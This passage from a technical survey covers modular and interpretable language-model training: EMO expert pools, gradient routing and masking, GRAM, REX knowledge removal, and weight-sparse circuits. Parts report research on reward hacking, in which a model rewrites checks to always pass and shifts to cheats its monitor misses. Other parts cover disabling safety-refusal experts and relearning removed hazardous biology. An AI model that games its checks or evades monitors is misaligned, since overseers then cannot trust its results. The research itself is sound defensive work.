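| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

If the pool size is two, the pool contains experts 1 and 2. A standard router that picks one expert per token would send the third token to expert 4. EMO sends that token to expert 2, whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

Ordinary load balancing conflicted with this rule, and the conflict made training unstable. Developers usually compute the load-balancing loss separately for each *micro-batch*, the few documents that one processor handles at a time. Suppose a micro-batch contains one document, whose tokens use 32 of 128 experts equally. The loss is then 128 × 32 × (1/32 × 1/32) = 4, while its minimum is 1. Training therefore pushes the tokens towards the other 96 experts, which the rule forbids them to use.

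Wang, Bhagia and Min solved the problem by counting how many tokens each expert receives across all the processors. If four documents use four separate pools of 32 experts, every expert gets an equal share of the tokens, and the loss falls to 1. The router can then use all the experts across documents while keeping each document within its pool.

They also had to vary the pool size. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6% with all 128. When they drew the size at random for each document, from 8 to nearly the full number, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

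### What EMO gains and what it costs

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and uses eight per token. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data, which makes it a good control.

For each subject area, they used sample questions to rank the experts by average probability, then kept the highest-ranked ones in every layer and deleted the rest. They also tested a third model, which was trained the standard way for the first trillion tokens and followed the pool rule only in the final stage. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on MMLU.

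| Experts kept | EMO | Pool rule in the final stage only | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 | 3.5 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | 2.9 | 6.9 | about 15 |

The full standard model scores 42.4%, so losing 15 points leaves it barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The third model did much better than that, although it followed the pool rule for only about 5% of its training. A developer might therefore be able to make an existing model more separable without retraining it from scratch.

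The averages exclude an MMLU category called "other", which collects subjects that fit nowhere else. In shorter training runs, small EMO subsets did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch. Excluding it makes the averages look slightly better, but the weak result would also be expected if each subset covers a particular subject.

EMO's experts also took on different roles from the standard model's. The researchers grouped tokens that went to similar experts and asked an AI model to describe each group. The groups were mostly types of word in the standard model, such as prepositions and proper names, whereas in EMO they were subjects, such as health and US politics. The division by subject was clearer in later layers than in early ones.

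Wang, Bhagia and Min write that the full EMO model matches the standard one, but it scores slightly lower on four of their five measures.

| Measure | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with generated answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Two shorter runs of 130 billion tokens show the same pattern, with EMO ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four. EMO's disadvantage is small but probably real. The gap on GSM8K is almost two points even though the standard model gets only 13.9% right, so it could matter more in a model that is good at mathematics.

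### The training rule or the router?

EMO and its control have the same experts and the same kind of router, so the difference between them comes from the training rule. Ternovtsii and Bilak instead changed the router and kept the training the same.

*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025) describes a router that should be easier to inspect. Each expert has a learned vector called an anchor, and the router scores the expert by the angle between its anchor and the token's vector. This lets a person see which anchors a token is closest to. The models were tiny, with 295 million total parameters, and were trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

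Over three training runs of each design, the ordinary router predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.45, compared with 12.57 for the anchor router. The routers scored about the same on two measures of how coherent and distinct the experts' tokens were, with 0.250 and 0.361 for the ordinary router and 0.232 and 0.362 for the anchor router. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that meaningful specialization comes from the training recipe rather than the type of router. Their recipe starts with one expert per token, later moves to four, and penalizes any expert whose average probability is too low or too high.

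The comparison is good evidence that the type of router made little difference at this size. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the recipe, because both routers used the same one. The recipe reduced the share of unused experts from about 30% to between 0 and 6%, but an expert can be used often without specializing in anything meaningful. By the paper's own estimate, about half of the specialization concerned grammar rather than meaning.

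EMO shows, at a much larger scale, that a training rule can make groups of experts work separately. The standard model has 128 experts per layer and stops working properly when a user keeps only the quarter that seem most relevant, so dividing a model into experts doesn't guarantee that they have separate functions. EMO has the same number of experts but keeps most of its accuracy when cut down the same way, because its training repeatedly required small groups of experts to process whole documents.

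In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer model can give each simple factual task, such as completing "Paris is in" with the right country, its own expert. The expert's size depends only on how many sentence patterns and facts the task has. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model. In their experiments on artificial data, losses that explicitly tied tasks to experts divided the tasks much more clearly than the standard losses did.

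### Does a working subset mean that the other experts lack the knowledge?

If a user keeps only 32 of EMO's 128 experts per layer for biology and the smaller model still answers biology questions, then those 32 are enough when combined with the rest of the smaller model. The other 96 may still contain knowledge of biology.

Some experts outside the 32 that the user kept probably learned biology too. Pool sizes during training ranged from 8 experts to all 127 routed ones, averaging about 67, so many biology documents must have trained some of these other experts. The same fact can also appear in documents on different subjects. For example, an article about a vaccine trial might go to a pool for news or business, whose experts could learn some biology from it. The attention modules and the shared expert also process every document, and every subset includes them.

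Wang, Bhagia and Min found that the accuracy of randomly chosen subsets of experts fell to chance as the subsets got smaller, so not every small group can answer the questions. But a random group may fail because it can't process ordinary sentences, even if it contains the relevant facts.

The direct test would be to delete only the biology experts and compare the loss of accuracy in biology with the loss in other subjects. Briefly training the model further on biology would then show whether the knowledge was gone or only harder to reach. Wang, Bhagia and Min haven't reported such a test. They suggest switching off groups of experts as a future use, for example to block risky biomedical knowledge or to remove adult content from a product for children.

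Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about standard models. Other researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its coding ability, or switched a model's safety refusals on and off by disabling a few experts. These results show that certain experts take part in coding or refusing, but those experts may also do other things.

A subset of experts that works well on biology is enough for someone who wants a smaller biology model. But withholding dangerous biology depends on the remaining experts failing at it, and EMO's training doesn't require that. It rewards a pool of experts for handling its own documents well, but doesn't penalize experts outside the pool that could handle them too. Gradient routing, by contrast, is designed to place chosen knowledge in chosen parameters from the start.

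## Gradient routing: training chosen parameters to hold chosen knowledge

Gradient routing lets the designer choose which parameters learn a subject, whereas in EMO the router picks which experts learn from a document. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed reserving part of a network for one subject, such as virology, and letting text labelled as virology update only that part. After training, a developer can inspect the reserved part, delete it to remove the subject from the model, or keep it for trusted users.

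The natural control is data filtering, which removes the virology text before training. Filtering is simpler, so gradient routing is worth using only if it does something filtering can't. Gradient routing's designers think it handles unlabelled virology text better.

### One training step with a mask

Gradient descent works as usual, except that a mask m multiplies each gradient. The mask is 1 for weights that an example may update and 0 for the others:

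w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

Take a network with two neurons and four weights. An ordinary neuron has the weights a₁ and a₂, and a reserved neuron has b₁ and b₂:

output = a₂a₁x + b₂b₁x

Suppose the input x is 1, the right output is 2, a₁ and b₁ are 1, and a₂ and b₂ are 0.5. The network returns 1. With the loss ½(output − 2)², the gradients are −0.5 for a₁ and b₁ and −1 for a₂ and b₂. The table shows the weights after one step of size 0.1 under the rules that *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) calls selective gradient masking.

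| Example | Rule | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Labelled virology | Update only the reserved neuron | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Unlabelled | Update everything | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Labelled general text | Switch the reserved neuron off | 1.075 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row the network returns only 0.5, so the error is larger and the ordinary neuron changes more. This trains the rest of the network to handle general text without the reserved part.

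The 2024 version instead blocked gradients at the outputs of a few layers. According to Shilov and colleagues, this disrupted training more and let some labelled text update weights outside the reserved part.

### Absorption

The mask strictly limits which weights labelled virology can change. Unlabelled virology can change all four weights, which could undo the separation, but Cloud and colleagues argue that much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved part, an effect they call *absorption*.

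In the example, ten steps on labelled virology raise the output from 1 to about 1.92. Every gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so an unlabelled virology example now raises a₂ by only 0.008, compared with 0.1 at the start. The reserved neuron already predicts most of the answer, so the ordinary neuron has little left to learn.

This can only happen if the reserved part is active when the network processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, a design where it isn't, in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. In DEMix, one expert processes the labelled forest stories and another processes everything else, including the unlabelled forest stories. Deleting the forest expert removed the subject only when every forest story had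 a label. With some labels missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering the training data did, but it also worsened predictions on other stories.

The effect also seems to extend to related subjects. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues confined the learning updates for the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers hadn't confined the updates for those words.

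### Measuring spillover

Shilov and colleagues, whose project was part of Anthropic's fellows program, measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text ends up outside the reserved part. They trained models of 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In the largest model, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer and one of the 32 heads (parallel units) in each attention module. They removed the labels from a random share of the Spanish stories.

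Spillover compares the amount of unlabelled Spanish a model read with the amount an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish equally well. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the spillover was 0.7%. The spillover stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For a filtered model, it is 100% by definition, because whatever the filter misses trains the whole network.

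Spillover was lower in larger models. This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of data. The largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Random labelling errors are easier to handle than real ones, so Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had labelled each article by its main topic, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. The team compared selective gradient masking with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

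The table shows how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and preserved more knowledge of related subjects. Its general knowledge was reduced by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text.

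A high loss could mean that the model still has the knowledge but can't use it, so the researchers retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology. The gradient-masked model and the model trained with the strict filter each needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, and the model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for the unwanted subject. A model treated with it needed only 13 million.

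These results suggest that most of the biology knowledge was gone. Some of it may have been only suppressed, because when the models started with equal general knowledge, the gradient-masked model at first recovered faster than the weakly filtered one.

The version that removed biology best was also bad at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. A looser version had a penalty of only 30% before deletion, but its penalty after deletion was 88%, lower than either filter's. A developer who wants one capable model for trusted users and one safe model for everyone else has to compromise between the two.

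### Up to five billion parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module to every MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text.

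A model's *compute ratio* is 1 if it matches a fully trained ordinary model and 0.5 if it matches one halfway through training. GRAM's ratio stayed close to filtering's at every size, and both ratios fell on the removed subjects as models grew. But Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post that larger models still predict the removed subjects better in absolute terms. Absolute performance matters more to someone worried about misuse. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

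GRAM's mask only partly keeps sensitive text from updating the shared weights, which learned from about half of those batches in the main experiments. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, nevertheless describes the modules as the only parts that learn from this text. Roland and colleagues varied the share of sensitive batches that updated the shared weights in a 26-million-parameter story model. Raising it from none to all improved the compute ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

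They also tested a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text, freezes it and then adds a small adapter for each subject. With accurate labels, this worked about as well as GRAM, so gradient routing isn't necessary for building a removable part. But when they removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

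That is the best evidence so far for using gradient routing with imperfect labels, but it covers only one model size and labels that were missing at random. A real classifier would be more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous details inside an ordinary news article. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Is absorption the explanation?

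Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in a trained model with the masks off. Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English text in the reserved weights, but gradients of similar size in the other weights. They treat this result as confirmation of absorption, although they acknowledge that the size of a gradient may not reflect how much knowledge it transfers.

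Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They added two sets of neurons to a finished model and let answers flagged as cheating update only one set, which they deleted after training.

In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing both a solution and the code that checked it. The monitor could recognize only the crudest cheat, replacing the check with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged answers, the model learned a different cheat and used it on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the deletion removed nearly all cheating, including the kinds the monitor couldn't recognize. The deletion worked because of the routing. When both sets of neurons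 learned from every answer, deleting one still left cheating on about 22% of attempts.

But absorption may not be the reason. The model had already learned the crude cheat, so it had little to gain from trying others, and the undetected kinds never became common during training. That left little for the reserved neurons to absorb. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and their measurements in small test environments didn't show the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

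They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of coding agents, with only 20% of the cheating examples labelled. When told to cheat, the resulting model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on roughly 30%. Without that instruction, the benefit was unclear. They trained each version only once and warn that useful skills can also end up in the deleted neurons.

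### Models that already contain the knowledge

A mask can keep new knowledge out of certain weights, but it doesn't remove what those weights already hold. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous biology out of three finished mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that biology text uses most, relative to general text.
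2. It trains the copies on biology and the original experts on general text, and steers biology tokens towards the copies.
3. It deletes the copies.
4. It applies a light version of RMU to suppress what remains.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The last two columns show accuracy after ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, with life-science material removed from the data. Jin and colleagues trained the model without the copies for one column, and for the other they reattached the copies during training and then deleted them again.

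| Model | Original | Copies deleted | After RMU | Trained without copies | Trained with copies, then deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

Deleting the copies left well over half of the above-chance score in all three models. RMU removed most of what remained, but in Qwen and Intern-S2, further training without the copies brought the score back almost exactly to its level before RMU. The training seems to have undone RMU's suppression but not the deletion.

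Jin and colleagues emphasize the last column, which fits a developer who finishes training before releasing the model. The second-to-last column is closer to the situation of someone who downloads the public version, because they don't have the copies. They would probably recover more if they trained on biology text.

The deletion also damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects. On the biology and health questions in MMLU, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within about one point of each other.

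### What deletion shows about where knowledge was stored

If deleting the reserved part hurts one subject far more than others, the network was relying on that part for the subject. A control with random deletions strengthens this conclusion. When Jin and colleagues deleted the copies from Intern-S2, the biology score fell from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%.

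A score of 64.3% means that much of the knowledge was also stored elsewhere in the network. Even a score near chance can mislead if the deletion has damaged the whole network. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the part reserved for virology in a 700-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The targeted effect became visible only after they repaired the model with a little general training and then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was then still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on web text.

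Relearning tests are more informative, especially when the model relearns as slowly as one that was never trained on the subject. Their results still depend on how much retraining the attacker can do. Roland and colleagues allowed about 500,000 tokens per subject for their larger models, and they expect more data to bring back part of the knowledge even in models trained on filtered data.

Cloud and colleagues made the most direct check in a small network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half, and added a penalty that favours small activations. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4, so the second half contained almost no usable information about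 those digits. The language-model studies include no equivalent test of everything that remains after deletion.

A model might also work out a missing fact from related ones it kept. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon, so removing only the most specific texts may not be enough. The experiments on removing knowledge mostly measured loss or multiple-choice accuracy, and neither shows whether a model could infer the missing fact. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same concern about models that keep learning after release. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering.

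## Weight-sparse transformers

Weight-sparse training uses a mask to decide which weights a network has, whereas the mask in gradient routing decides which weights a text may change. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly every weight held at zero, so that people could trace the few remaining connections. Some parts of these models are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, but later studies have questioned how well such drawings describe the whole model.

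### Keeping one weight in a thousand

An ordinary training step adjusts every weight slightly. After each step, Gao and colleagues keep only the entries of each weight matrix that are furthest from zero and set the others to exactly zero. The table shows a neuron that has six possible inputs and can keep two nonzero weights.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
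| Before the step | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the gradient update | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| After the cut | 0.81 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron has swapped its second input for its third. The designers set the number of connections, and training determines where they go. A zeroed weight starts each step at zero, so it can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept. Training works better if the network starts dense, so the researchers gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

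In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in a typical model could read from 2,048 channels of the residual stream (the individual numbers in the vector), so at that sparsity it keeps about two inputs on average. Working neurons usually have more connections than that. The procedure avoids leaving a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, to reduce the chance that it stops activating, and many of the models are less sparse. OpenAI's 2025 announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, describes neurons with "a few dozen connections".

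Most weights are forced to be zero, so only a few need checking to see what can directly affect a neuron. This doesn't guarantee that the neuron's activity will be interpretable, since two connections are enough to mix two unrelated features. The researchers expect readable neurons to follow indirectly, because a tight limit on connections discourages spreading a concept over many neurons, which takes many connections.

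The network has one dense part, a 2,048 × 2,048 table of scores that makes each possible next token more or less likely according to the current one. The table bypasses the sparse weights, but it is easy to read because each entry only measures how strongly one token predicts another. It also means the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs.

### Pruning a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code that OpenAI had generated with versions of GPT-4. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks they had written, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

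For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. They treat the model as a graph, where a *node* is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They prune the graph as follows:

1. Every node gets an on/off switch that applies to all prompts and all positions in the text.
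2. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. This is called *mean ablation*.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes still on.
4. A final search finds the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

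On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Since the losses matched, worse code prediction does not explain why the sparse model was easier to read.

Part of the difference may come from the definition of an edge, though. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons that read from ten channels. It would have 100 edges in a dense model, where every neuron has a weight for every channel, but might have only 10 in a sparse model. A reader has fewer connections to trace in the sparse model, but the lower count doesn't show that its neurons have clearer meanings.

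In the reverse test, the researchers froze only the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the task collapsed. Barez and colleagues call a circuit *sufficient* if it reproduces a behaviour alone and *necessary* if removing it degrades the behaviour. They report that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. OpenAI's circuits did unusually well by that standard.

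### The string-closing circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it depends on one attention head. The head computes a *key* and a *value* for each earlier token and a *query* for the current token. It gives the most weight to tokens whose keys match the query, and copies their values.

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds positively to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another responds positively to a double quotation mark and negatively to a single one.
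2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second neuron's signal as the value.
3. The last token of the string sends a query that is nearly the same in every prompt. The head therefore finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type.
4. A positive result makes the double closing mark more likely, and a negative result makes the single one more likely.

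Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 5, and the two words after it have keys of 0. After the softmax, the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 2) = 98.7% of the attention, so the two words hardly affect the output. If the opening mark's value is +1 when it is a double mark and −1 when it is a single mark, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99 respectively.

Gao and colleagues checked part of this account on all kinds of code. Replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query. Treating the query as constant therefore describes that channel well across the training data, though not completely.

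The circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the model. The model uses nine of these edges to close strings, and the other 32 may matter for other behaviours. The researchers looked at the nodes' activations over all the training data and found that some nodes had exactly one meaning and others didn't. A label such as "quote detector" can therefore be right for this task but omit what the neuron does elsewhere.

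### A circuit that predicts mistakes

Another circuit predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high.

This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues tried longer nested lists, and the unpruned model failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability also failed on these lists. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list could also make the sparse model close the list with two brackets.

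These predictions are better evidence than the task loss that the circuit describes the real model, because nobody had adjusted the circuit to fit the new inputs. But describing this circuit took more manual work than describing the one for strings. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The six channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted only those by hand, which took about a day each.

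### Size, training length and cost

Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller, the measure of readability used here. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width also made circuits smaller, but it worsened predictions. Larger sparse models can therefore offer a better tradeoff between ability and readability, at least over the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which the version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 still lists as a challenge.

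Longer training is also a concern, because training on more text generally made the pruned circuits larger, even though it lowered the loss. The researchers mention this only briefly in an appendix, but it matters for large-scale training, which normally uses more data as well as more parameters.

Besides circuit size, another reasonable measure of readability is whether a circuit's nodes can be reduced to two values, since an on/off signal is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. When the researchers tried reducing every node this way, it tended to work better in models with *more* nonzero weights for the same total size.

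The main obstacle is that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. In principle, a network whose weights are mostly zero needs less arithmetic, but AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training takes further computation because the procedure computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which zeros should become nonzero again.

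Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware couldn't close the gap, because it would have to route each weight individually. They think the method is unlikely to ever produce a frontier model. In a forum post with the paper's title, leogao (2025) gives a more modest goal, a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its circuits might show researchers what to look for in larger models. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied by asking how the approach would extend to things like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

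### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models might still help to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with *bridges*. Before each attention module and each MLP, one small network translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others:

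- a translation loss, which penalizes differences between translated activations and real ones
- a loss for runs that start in the dense model and finish in the sparse one, which penalizes predictions that differ from the dense model's
- the same loss for runs that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one

A person can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the dense model. In one test, both models had four layers and the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers moved the sparse model's "quote type" channel towards its value for a single mark. Carrying this change over to the dense model steeply raised its probability of closing the string with a single mark. In another test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" like one beginning with "while", which should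 end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

The tests show that some readable directions in the sparse model correspond to usable ones in the dense model, but not that the two models compute their answers the same way. The tests cover two behaviours, and the researchers picked the node for each by hand. Bridges also make the sparse model a stand-in for the dense one, and intrinsic interpretability was meant to avoid the need for stand-ins.

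Other researchers make an existing model sparser instead of training a second one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention patterns and reports that the original loss is preserved while fewer components take part in each behaviour. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite each dense matrix W as a product of two sparse ones:

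W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with matrix pairs of this kind gave a loss of 3.90, and a little more training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, reached 3.45.

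The rewritten model needed 21 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the one trained from scratch. The 21 million tokens cover only the conversion and exclude the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2, so the total needed to produce a sparse model this way is higher. Yan and colleagues also rewrote a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any model trained with sparse weights in these studies.

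### Does the circuit show what the model does?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on simple English stories, and the main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did. The researcher measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the dense model's extra edges can't explain the difference. The circuits also looked readable.

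Further tests suggested that the pruning could produce circuits that weren't faithful to the model. The simplest test used a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

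Pruning can do this because it chooses among thousands of nodes, and each removal changes the signals that the remaining nodes receive. A search that rewards only low task loss can find a combination that happens to give the right answer. The final LayerNorm makes this easier by amplifying whatever small signal is left. When the replication held the LayerNorm's scaling at its original values, the circuits needed to reach the same task loss were much larger.

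Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In one circuit, the full model's attention head attended to the name earlier in the sentence, while the pruned head spread its attention evenly over every token. The pruned circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly only to names.

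The last test was whether a circuit makes the same predictions as the model on new inputs. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. If the two people in every prompt have opposite genders, a circuit can predict the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender.

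The full model got 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it must mostly have used a rule like the first. The replication pruned it 100 times on opposite-gender prompts, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many used the second rule, giving the right word almost no probability on same-gender prompts. An overseer who relied on one of those circuits would have wrongly expected the full model to fail on same-gender prompts.

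The author blames the pruning algorithm for these results and says they have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also differed from the original method by setting inactive nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun.

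The replication therefore casts more doubt on some of the original findings than on others. The bracket circuit correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model, which the unfaithful circuits in the replication would not have done. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain, because it is an average over circuits that were mostly never interpreted, and a more faithful method might find a different ratio. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of with an average.

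The same difficulty affects circuits in other models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by four automated methods across 14 tasks. The circuit with the better score on the usual faithfulness measures sometimes behaved worse on new examples. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million total parameters to choose steps in simple logical proofs. They compared a dense version with one that was 75% sparse. The connections in the two models' circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random ones would. The attention heads overlapped much more, but not when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

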